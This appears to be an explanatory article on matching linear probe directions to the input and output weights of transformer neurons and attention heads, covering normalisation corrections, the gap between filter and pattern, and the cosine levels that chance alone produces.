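# Matching linear probe directions to the weights of neurons and attention heads

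## Linear probes, neurons and attention heads

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they predict a labelled feature of the input. Researchers have used probes to look for grammatical categories, the latitude of cities and the truth of statements in language models. A successful probe gives a direction in the network's activation space from which the feature can be read, but this doesn't show that the network uses that direction. One way to investigate is to compare the direction with the network's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. If a component takes its input from nearly the same direction, or sends its output along it, that is a reason to think the feature plays a part in the computation. This comparison is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out step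 by step how a trained network produces its outputs. It is mostly applied to transformers, the architecture of current language models.

### The residual stream

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. It then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), and every layer adds its result to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After $L$ blocks it is

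$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(\text{attn}_l + \text{mlp}_l\right)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding. Nothing in the sum overwrites anything else: what one layer adds stays until a later layer adds something that cancels it. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream when it takes dot products between the stream and its own weight vectors, and that it "writes" when it adds a vector. The words mean no more than that. Both operations are linear and all layers share one vector space, so it makes sense to hold a direction from one layer against the weights of another. A normalisation step does rescale the stream before each layer, but up to a varying scale factor one can fold it into the neighbouring weights.

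A basis is the set of axes used to split a vector into separate numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. An individual entry of the stream, such as entry 417, therefore has no particular meaning. The angle between two directions may be meaningful, because the rotation doesn't change it.

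Some new models no longer use the plain sum. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) widened the stream into several parallel streams, with the update $X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$, where $F_l$ is the layer itself and the mixing matrices $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ depend partly on the token. Kimi (2026) built Kimi K3 on Attention Residuals, which replace the fixed sum with a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). In both designs, a layer still takes in a single vector of ordinary width, so its input weights can still be interpreted in the same way, but the path from one layer's output to another's input is more complicated. Researchers have searched for neurons aligned with probes in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on board-game transcripts, and in Meta's Llama-2 models, both of which use the plain sum.

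### MLP layers as sums over neurons

In its older form an MLP layer multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. Leaving out bias terms, one can take the two matrices apart and write the layer as a sum over its hidden units, the neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i \, w_{\text{out},i}, \qquad a_i = \sigma(w_{\text{in},i} \cdot x)$$

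Here $x$ is the normalised stream and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GELU, a smoother relative. Each neuron has two weight vectors of the same width as the stream. The dot product of $x$ with the input weights $w_{\text{in},i}$ determines the neuron's activation $a_i$. The neuron then adds its output weights $w_{\text{out},i}$, scaled by $a_i$, to the stream. Unlike the stream, neurons have a privileged basis, because $\sigma$ acts on each one separately and a rotation among them would change the result. This is the main reason for studying neurons individually.

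A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 neurons per stream dimension in the earlier layers and as many in the later ones. They suggest that the model handles this through superposition, storing more features than there are dimensions, so that the features' directions must overlap. Some of that overlap, called interference, serves no purpose and can make a neuron look aligned with a feature that it has no function for.

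Most current models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input vectors instead of one:

$$a_i = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},i} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up},i} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This version is called SwiGLU, and GEGLU is the same except that it uses GELU in place of Swish. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several such gates on a text-to-text model, shrinking the hidden layer from 3,072 to 2,048 units so that the extra matrix didn't add parameters or computation. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and credited it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Even so, Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture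 Comparison*, treats SwiGLU as the standard replacement for GELU, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

A gated neuron has three weight vectors to compare with a probe, while an ungated neuron has two. Gating also makes a neuron's output depend less directly on whether it is active. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that the second factor can be strongly negative while the gate is open, in which case the neuron subtracts its output weights from the residual stream, which a ReLU neuron can never do.

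Many recent models also replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, which consists of several parallel MLPs and a router that selects a few of them for each token. According to Raschka, such a layer in DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts, 9 of which run for each token. The formulas above hold inside each expert, but a neuron contributes nothing if the router did not select its expert, however well the neuron's input weights match the stream.

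### Attention heads

MLP layers work on one token position at a time. Moving information between positions is the job of attention, and an attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. For a destination position $i$, a head gives every position $j$ up to and including $i$ a weight $A_{ij}$, and then copies something from each position in proportion to its weight. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two jobs separate cleanly:

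$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the formula leaves out a constant scaling factor. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK matrix. It takes the residual stream vectors at the destination and the source and returns a score for how strongly the destination attends to the source. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from a position it attends to and in which direction it writes the copy. With the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream, because no $\sigma$ is applied.

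Both matrices are as wide as the stream, but their rank is at most the head dimension, often only 64 or 128, so a head reads from and writes to small subspaces of the stream. In newer models, groups of heads commonly share their key and value matrices ($W_K$ and $W_V$), so the QK matrices within a group have a factor in common. After multiplying by $W_Q$ or $W_K$ and before taking the dot product, many models also rotate the queries and keys according to position, and some normalise them. In these models, $W_Q^\top W_K$ only approximates what the head computes.

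### How researchers train a probe

Suppose the question is whether a model's activations carry the latitude of a place. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. Stack $n$ such vectors as the rows of a matrix $A$ and put the true latitudes in a column $y$. Ridge regression then finds the weight vector

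$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|y - Aw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top y$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, with a strength $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation. This makes the probe less likely to memorise its training examples, which is a risk with thousands of free parameters. On places outside the training set, the probes for the largest Llama-2 model explained 91% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Small nonlinear networks did only slightly better, at 93%.

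Probes for yes-or-no features usually use logistic regression, which fits $p(\text{yes}) = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x + b)})$ by making the correct labels as probable as possible. With more than two classes, the probe has one weight vector per class and applies a softmax to the scores. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this form in *Emergent World Representations* to classify each square of an Othello board as black, white or empty. Only differences between the class vectors affect the predicted probabilities, so the direction for "black rather than white" is the black vector minus the white vector.

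In each case the prediction depends on the stream only through its dot product with $w$, the probe direction. The prediction changes when the stream moves along $w$ but not when it moves at right angles to it. The probe direction may differ from the direction in which the stream moves when the feature itself changes. The inverse matrix in the ridge formula tilts $\hat{w}$ away from directions in which unrelated things vary a lot, which helps prediction but makes $\hat{w}$ harder to interpret.

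To compare a probe direction with a weight vector, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The probe direction $(1, 2, 2)$ and a neuron's input weights $(2, 1, 2)$ both have length 3. Their dot product is 8, so their cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Input weights of $(2, -2, 1)$ are at a right angle to the probe direction, so the cosine is 0. Input weights of $(-2, -4, -4)$ point in the opposite direction, so the cosine is −1, and their greater length doesn't affect it.

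### Decodable and used

A good probe score shows that a linear readout can extract the information from the activations. Researchers have long made the mistake of inferring from this that the model uses the information, and the mistake arises in more than one way.

The probe may build the feature out of simpler ones, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark raise about their own result. Suppose a model does not represent latitude and has only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could add up the country directions, each multiplied by its country's latitude, and place every city at the centre of its country. It would score well even though the latitudes came from the labels. To test this, they trained probes with whole countries left out. In the largest model, the error on those countries rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to get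 a missing country's relative position right and its absolute position wrong. This counts against the model having only country features, but they concede that it could have a hierarchy of membership features that ignores national borders.

A probe can also detect a property that is only a by-product of another. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that relies on word identity, since activations that reveal which word is present also reveal its category. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, which assign random labels to words and check how well a probe learns them; *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives a short account. Probes can even extract information from an untrained network. When Li and colleagues trained linear probes on a randomly initialised Othello-GPT, the error was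 27% to 29%, against 47% for always guessing "empty". The random weights preserve some information about the moves, but the network has not learned to use the board.

Activations can also affect a model's output when probes decode little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects and reports that swapping the activations of some middle-layer tokens changes the model's answer, although probes recover little about the count from those tokens.

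There are broadly two ways to go beyond the probe score. One is to intervene on the activations while the model runs, either by removing the probe direction (ablation) or by pasting in activations from a different run (activation patching), and see whether the output changes. This is the most direct test available of whether the model uses the direction, but the results can be hard to interpret, because a model may use a direction even when ablating it barely changes the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could decode how deeply nested a position was, yet ablating that direction hardly affected accuracy, while blocking attention to the one matching bracket cut long-distance accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further interventions,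 on the queries and keys, indicated that the decodable directions do help the attention layer find the matching bracket.

The other way is to inspect the weights, which requires no new run of the model and points to particular neurons or heads. Its main advantage is that the weights were learned without the probe's labels. The neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark matched to their probes "received no supervision other than from next-token prediction". This bears directly on the country problem, because a neuron whose input weights match the latitude probe computes the same weighted sum as the probe. The model therefore computes that sum itself, whatever simpler features went into it. However, the probe and the weights are not fully independent. The activations used to train the probe are partly sums of earlier neurons' output weights, so a probe can inherit a direction from a neuron that merely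 contributes a lot of variance.

A feature can also align well with a probe without having much effect on the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Of the 100 features best aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers. Ablating 16 that ranked high only on alignment flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Tiwari and colleagues compared the probe with dictionary directions, not with the model's own weights, so the result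 applies to neurons only by analogy.

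## What it means for a weight to read or write a probed feature

Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose input or output weights have a high cosine similarity with a probe direction, and described them as reading from or writing to a direction similar to the probe's. A neuron's read alignment is the cosine similarity between its input weights and the probe direction, and its write alignment is the same measure for its output weights. These names are slightly too strong. A neuron can have high write alignment with a latitude probe without writing latitude, because the best direction for reading a feature usually differs from the direction in which the residual stream moves as the feature changes.

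### Computing the alignment

An MLP layer takes its input from the residual stream just before it and adds its output just after. The natural way to test read alignment is therefore to use a probe trained on the stream entering the layer, and the natural way to test write alignment is to use one trained on the stream leaving it. Researchers often match probes to layers less strictly. Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained probes on the stream after layer 6 and compared them with the input weights of neurons in layer 5. Nanda chose those neurons because editing the stream along the probe direction worked best between layers 4 and 5, and the probe was also accurate on the stream after layer 4. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) describes a stricter method, which trains a separate Othello-GPT probe for every layer and counts the neurons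 whose cosine similarity with the probe exceeds 0.2.

A probe's direction may need converting before it is compared with a neuron's weights. Many training scripts first standardise the activations, subtracting a mean $m_k$ from each entry and dividing by a standard deviation $s_k$. The probe's score is then $\sum_k w_k (x_k - m_k)/s_k$, so its direction in the actual stream has entries $w_k/s_k$. The unconverted entries $w_k$ are in standardised coordinates, which no neuron uses. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) makes this correction before taking cosines.

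The input weights need a correction too, because a neuron never receives the raw stream. In older models, a LayerNorm step comes first:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{s(x)} + \beta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the entries of $x$, $s(x)$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ is a learned gain for each entry, $\beta$ is a learned offset, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Putting this into the neuron's dot product and collecting everything that multiplies $x$ gives

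$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot \text{LN}(x) = \frac{\tilde{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot x}{s(x)} + w_{\text{in}} \cdot \beta, \qquad \tilde{w}_{\text{in}} = C(\gamma \odot w_{\text{in}})$$

where $C$ subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each of them. The vector to compare with the probe is $\tilde{w}_{\text{in}}$. The scale $s(x)$ varies from token to token, but it is always positive and doesn't affect the cosine. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so there $C$ drops out and only the gain remains.

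The gain can change the cosine considerably. Input weights of $(1, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.71 with a probe direction of $(1, 0)$. Folding in a gain of $(2, 0.5)$ changes the weights to $(2, 0.5)$ and raises the cosine to 0.97. Gerstner and Schütze leave the gain out for simplicity (some of the models they study have none). *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) applies it before measuring the length of the gate vectors.

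In most models, output weights write directly to the residual stream, so they need no gain. Some models, such as Gemma 3, also normalise each layer's output before adding it to the stream, and the gain from this normalisation should be included in the output weights. In a model with LayerNorm, every later layer subtracts the mean, so adding the same constant to every entry of a vector has no effect. One should therefore subtract the mean from both the output weights and the probe direction.

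The last step is to scale all the vectors to length one, compute each neuron's cosine with the probe direction, and rank the neurons. A gated neuron has two read alignments, one for the gate and one for the up-projection. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) instead uses $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both the up-projection and the output weights leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of the cosine for either of these weights therefore means little by itself, so it makes sense to rank by absolute value.

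Some features need several probe directions. Nanda used two for each Othello square, one for "mine rather than theirs" and one for "empty rather than occupied". For such features, we can also measure how much of a neuron's input weight vector lies in the space spanned by all the probe directions. Adding the separate cosines doesn't give this, because the directions overlap and the sum would count some of the weight twice.

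### What an aligned neuron does to the readout

Let $p$ be a probe direction of length one and call $p \cdot x$ the probe's readout. The MLP layer adds $\sum_i a_i w_{\text{out},i}$ to the stream, so, leaving out the layer's bias, the readout changes by

$$\Delta(p \cdot x) = \sum_i a_i \,(w_{\text{out},i} \cdot p) = \sum_i a_i \,\|w_{\text{out},i}\| \cos(w_{\text{out},i}, p)$$

Each neuron's share is exactly $a_i (w_{\text{out},i} \cdot p)$. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of calculation direct feature attribution, by analogy with direct logit attribution, which projects a component's output onto the direction that raises the score of a particular next token. Nanda had already used it on Othello-GPT, splitting the readout for each square into contributions from each attention and MLP layer. At the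 move Nanda examined, the MLP layers contributed little to "mine or theirs" except on a stripe of squares the opponent had just captured.

Write alignment is only one of three factors in the formula. A neuron with a cosine of 0.6, output weights of length 1 and an activation of 0.1 raises the readout by 0.06. Another with a cosine of 0.1, output weights of length 2 and an activation of 3 raises it by 0.6, ten times as much, but would rank far below the first by cosine. The cosine is the same for every input, but the contribution varies with the activation, so measuring it requires a set of texts. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) projected neurons' outputs onto a toxicity probe, using each neuron's activation averaged over 20 generated tokens for each of 1,199 prompts.

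Even a large average contribution may have nothing to do with the feature. If a neuron adds the same amount to the readout on every input, it shifts all the scores together and separates nothing. For a yes-or-no feature, what neuron $i$ adds to the gap between the two classes is

$$\left(\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{yes}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{no}}\right)(w_{\text{out},i} \cdot p)$$

where the bars denote average activations on inputs with and without the feature. I.e. an aligned neuron helps write the distinction only if it is also more (or less) active when the feature is present.

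All of this is exact for a probe on the raw stream immediately after the layer. If the probe is applied to a normalised stream, the normalisation scale depends on every component, so dividing up the readout requires holding that scale fixed, as *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) does when it traces contributions to a model's output scores. If the probe is several layers later, the neuron also changes what the layers in between add, and direct attribution misses this indirect effect. Activation patching captures both the direct and indirect effects, but it requires a separate run of the model for each component, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) notes.

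### The probe direction and the feature direction

So far $p$ has stood for the feature, but the probe direction and the feature direction can differ. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and used the weights to judge which brain regions were involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explains why this goes wrong. It distinguishes a filter, the weight vector that extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, the vector showing how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to suppress everything else as well as amplify the signal, which can make it very different from the pattern. In a transformer, the probe direction $p$ is a filter and the feature direction $f$ is a pattern.

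A two-dimensional stream is enough to show the difference. Let

$$x = s\,(1, 0) + d\,\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $s$ is the feature and $d$ is an independent distractor. When $s$ changes, the stream moves along $f = (1, 0)$. A probe that used $f$ would read $s + 0.71d$, which is contaminated. The best decoder is at right angles to the distractor's direction, $p = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and reads $0.71s$ with no error at all. Haufe and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which one electrode picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. The optimal classifier subtracts the second from the first, so an electrode that carries none of the signal gets just as large a weight. In another of their examples it gets twice the weight.

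Now suppose that a neuron has one of the four vectors below as its input or output weights.

| Weight vector | Cosine with $p$ | Cosine with $f$ | As input weights: dot product with $x$ | As output weights: effect of one unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.71 | 1 | $s + 0.71d$ | raises $s$ by 1 |
| $(0, -1)$ | 0.71 | 0 | $-0.71d$ | raises $s$ by 1, lowers $d$ by 1.41 |
| $(0.71, -0.71)$ | 1 | 0.71 | $0.71s$ | raises $s$ by 1.41, lowers $d$ by 1 |
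| $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 0 | 0.71 | $0.71s + d$ | raises $d$ by 1 |

A neuron that writes $(1, 0)$ and a neuron that writes $(0, -1)$ have the same write alignment, 0.71, and raise the readout by the same amount. Only the first writes the feature, in the sense that it moves the stream exactly as a rise in $s$ would. The second moves the stream at right angles to $f$. The table describes its output as a mixture of more $s$ and less $d$, but the distractor is the larger part of that mixture. The problem is worse on the input side, where a neuron with input weights $(0, -1)$ also has a read alignment of 0.71, even though it responds only to the distractor and carries no information about $s$.

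Using $f$ instead of $p$ doesn't remove the problem. The neuron in the last row writes only the distractor, yet its cosine with $f$ is 0.71 because the feature and the distractor overlap. Its cosine with $p$ is 0, which reveals that it isn't writing the feature. These ambiguities disappear at cosines close to 1, but at the values researchers usually find, it helps to have both cosines.

Getting from $p$ to $f$ takes one line of algebra. Take the mean out of $x$, write $r = p \cdot x$ for the readout, and look for the vector $a$ such that $x = a\,r + \varepsilon$, where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $r$. Multiplying by $r$ and averaging gives

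$$a = \frac{\Sigma p}{p^\top \Sigma p}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is Haufe and colleagues' result for the case of a single probe. In the example, with $s$ and $d$ both of variance one, $\Sigma p = (0.71, 0)$, which points along $f$ as it should. The two directions coincide if, for instance, the entries of the stream are uncorrelated and equally variable.

There is also a way to estimate $f$ without a probe. For a least-squares probe, $\Sigma p$ is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the labels, and with yes-or-no labels that covariance is proportional to the difference in means, the average activation with the feature minus the average without it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, derive the same identity for the Fisher discriminant, a classic linear classifier. They also study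 a family of directions that runs from the discriminant to the difference in means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means and $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance. A ridge probe on binary labels also belongs to this family, with $\lambda$ set by its penalty. A stronger penalty brings a probe closer to $f$, so two researchers who regularise differently will report different alignments for the same neurons.

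The gap is large in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two directions for 150 probes across 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The pattern computed from the probe was almost identical to the difference in means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the probe direction and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. At a cosine of 0.30, a neuron that writes $f$ perfectly has a write alignment of only 0.30, while a neuron that writes at right angles to $f$ could have a write alignment as high as $\sqrt{1 - 0.30^2} \approx 0.95$.

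Probe directions are also less reproducible than differences in means. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages*, directions computed from two halves of the same English data had a cosine similarity of 0.858 for differences in means and 0.516 for probe weights. For Yoruba in the same model, neither method gave a stable direction (0.105 and −0.016). An unstable direction can't be expected to match a fixed weight vector closely, even if the model represents the feature.

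The model's behaviour mostly follows $f$ more than $p$. Sadeghi and Becker added directions from their family to the streams of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, scaling them so that each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truth and sentiment, the direction that changed behaviour most lay closer to the difference in means than the direction that decoded best, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had an effect 27% to 56% stronger than the difference in means, though this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and the steering used matching texts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) had reported a similar pattern when reflecting the stream in the plane at right angles to each direction. There, differences in means changed the output more than logistic regression or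 discriminant directions did, with more random effects in early layers.

The difference in means contains some of the distractor's direction if the distractor tends to be higher when the feature is present. In Othello, for example, a corner square can only be occupied if at least one of its neighbours is, so the average stream with an occupied corner differs from the average with an empty one partly because of the neighbours. Solving this problem requires data in which the feature varies independently of the things it usually occurs with, rather than a better estimator.

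### Four comparisons

With two directions and two sets of weights, there are four cosines one might compute.

| | Input weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction $p$ | Does the neuron compute the same readout as the probe? | Does the neuron's activity change the probe's readout? |
| Feature direction $f$ | Does the neuron's input change when the feature alone changes? | Does the neuron move the stream the way the feature does? |

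Comparing $p$ with input weights, and $f$ with output weights, pairs vectors of the same kind. Input weights and a probe both turn a stream vector into a number, while output weights and a feature direction are both displacements of the stream. Sadeghi and Becker make the same distinction when they carry directions from one model to another, because they have to map probes and displacements by different rules. The cosines of $p$ with output weights and of $f$ with input weights are still useful, but they depend on the choice of coordinates even more than other cosines do. Published searches, including Gurnee and Tegmark's and Nanda's, have mostly used the probe direction for both input and output weights. Their write alignments therefore measure a neuron's effect on the probe's readout, which doesn't establish whether the neuron writes the feature itself.

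Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, also use different reference directions for reading and writing. They compare matrices that read from the stream with the main directions of the activations, and matrices that write to it with the directions that most affect next-token scores. They do this because gradient descent builds the updates to a reading matrix out of the activations. Across 12 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the 50 main activation directions accounted for 1.36 times as much of the size of the changes to MLP input matrices and value matrices as they would for random changes. So a feature that accounts for much of the variance may overlap slightly with neurons' input weights even if those neurons are unrelated to it.

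For input weights there is a better measure than the plain cosine if one has the activations to hand, which anyone who has trained a probe does. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) defines a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

This is the correlation between the two readouts $u \cdot x$ and $v \cdot x$ over the data. In the worked example, it is 0 between $p$ and the input weights $(0, -1)$, and 0.82 between $p$ and $(1, 0)$, so it distinguishes two neurons that have the same plain cosine with $p$. Because $\Sigma p$ points along $f$, the numerator is proportional to the neuron's dot product with the feature direction, which connects the two entries in the table's first column. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares truth probes from different domains with each other,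 not with neurons. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe from one domain worked in another, against 56% for the plain cosine.

### The five premises

The argument from "these vectors are aligned" to "the model reads or writes this feature" needs five premises.

1. The probe found the model's direction. High accuracy doesn't establish this. Nanda remarks that a probe with a cosine of only 0.7 to the "true" direction might work perfectly well. Depending on the comparison, the direction in question may be the one the model reads or the one along which the feature moves.

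2. The alignment exceeds chance. Llama-2-7B has 352,256 MLP neurons, and the best match among so many will look respectable for any direction, including a random one.

3. The overlap has a function. Some overlap is useful. In Othello, only empty squares are legal moves, so the direction for "A4 is empty" ought to overlap with the direction that raises the score for playing A4. Other overlap is interference from superposition, and the cosine is the same number in both cases.

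4. The unit is one the model computes with. A feature may be spread over many neurons, none of them strongly aligned. The evidence is mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer using units that are rarely active. In most of them, a distinct cluster of units matched a single neuron on both the input and the output side, with cosines above 0.6. The units outside the cluster had no such counterpart.

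5. The unit affects outputs on real inputs. A well-aligned neuron may hardly ever be active, or later layers may cancel what it adds. Even direct attribution, which does take activations into account, can fail here. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two reward models, which score a language model's answers. One of them projects the final stream onto a single learned vector, so its score splits exactly into contributions from each attention and MLP layer. The other has 19 such vectors and weights them according to the prompt. For that model, Nadaf's software by default projects onto the average of the 19, which is an approximation. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effects of activation patching on about 695 pairs of answers per model. The average rank correlation was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, so the layers that contributed most to the score were not the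 ones whose replacement changed it most.

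## How large a cosine chance alone produces

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular but rarely exactly so. Interpreting the best match from a search through many neurons requires knowing how good the best match would have been with random weights.

### One random pair

Let $u$ be a probe direction of length one and $v$ a random vector of length one, with every direction equally likely. We can rotate the axes so that $u$ lies along the first one, and the cosine is then just $v_1$, the first entry of $v$. The squares of the $d$ entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so $v_1^2$ averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the full density:

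$$g(c) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

At the widths of real models, the cosine between two random directions is almost normally distributed. Its standard deviation is 0.044 in a residual stream of 512 dimensions and 0.016 in one of 4,096.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this result to set a significance threshold of three standard deviations, or 0.108, for text embeddings with 768 dimensions. That threshold is reasonable for a single pair of vectors chosen in advance, but much too lenient for a search over many neurons. In a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream, a layer of 3,072 neurons with random weights would have about eight neurons with cosines beyond ±0.108.

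### The best of many

For large $d$, the probability that one random cosine exceeds $t$ is at most about $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $N$ comparisons, the expected number above $t$ is then at most $N e^{-dt^2/2}$, which equals one at

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

This slightly overestimates the largest chance cosine. The normal distribution's actual tail gives values about a tenth lower, shown in the last column below.

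| Search | $d$ | $N$ | $\sqrt{2 \ln N/d}$ | Level that one random cosine should exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Othello-GPT layer: 2,048 neurons, 64 probe directions | 512 | 131,072 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| All neurons of GPT-2 medium, one direction | 1,024 | 98,304 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| All neurons of Llama-2-7B, one direction | 4,096 | 352,256 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

These figures are for positive cosines. If strongly negative ones also count as matches, $N$ doubles, which adds less than 0.01 in each case. $N$ matters little because it enters only through its logarithm. A search a hundred times larger in Llama-2-7B would raise the figure only from 0.08 to 0.09. The width of the stream matters much more. A cosine of 0.2, which is a published threshold for Othello-GPT, is unremarkable as the best result of the search in that model, but in Llama-2-7B it is almost 13 standard deviations from zero.

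A cosine can be badly misleading if one ignores how many neurons were searched to find it. In Llama-2-7B, a cosine of 0.08 is five standard deviations from zero, so a single comparison would reach it by chance with probability less than one in four million. But across 352,256 neurons with random weights, the largest cosine would be expected to come close to 0.08. Cai and colleagues describe the same problem in statistics as spurious correlation, which can be very large in low dimensions. Among 50 random vectors with 30 entries each, the largest correlation between any two can be as high as 0.615.

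For the same reason, taking a fixed number of top-ranked neurons proves nothing by itself. One search for toxicity neurons took the top 128 in GPT-2 medium, or one neuron in 768, and would have listed 128 whether or not the model had any toxicity neurons. One random cosine in 768 lies more than 3.0 standard deviations above zero, and the standard deviation here is 1/32, so with random weights all 128 would exceed about 0.09. The informative measure is how far the cosines on the list exceed the 0.09 to 0.13 that random weights would produce.

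### Sharing a subspace

The argument for a single direction carries over to features with several probe directions. If the subspace they span has $k$ dimensions, rotate the axes so that it occupies the first $k$ of them. The squares of those $k$ entries average $1/d$ each, so a random vector has on average a share

$$\frac{k}{d}$$

of its squared length inside the subspace. Nanda's two directions for each of the 64 Othello squares span up to 128 of Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions, so random input weights would have 25% of their squared length there. The best of 2,048 random neurons would have about 35%. (If some of the probe directions are combinations of others, $k$ is the number of independent ones.)

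Chance alone also produces high cosines for attention heads, because each head reads from a whole subspace. With a head dimension of 128 and a residual stream dimension of 768, a random head's subspace contains about a sixth of any probe direction's squared length. The cosine between the probe direction and its projection onto the subspace is then about 0.41, which would be striking for a neuron but is the chance level for a head of this size.

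### Real vectors favour some directions

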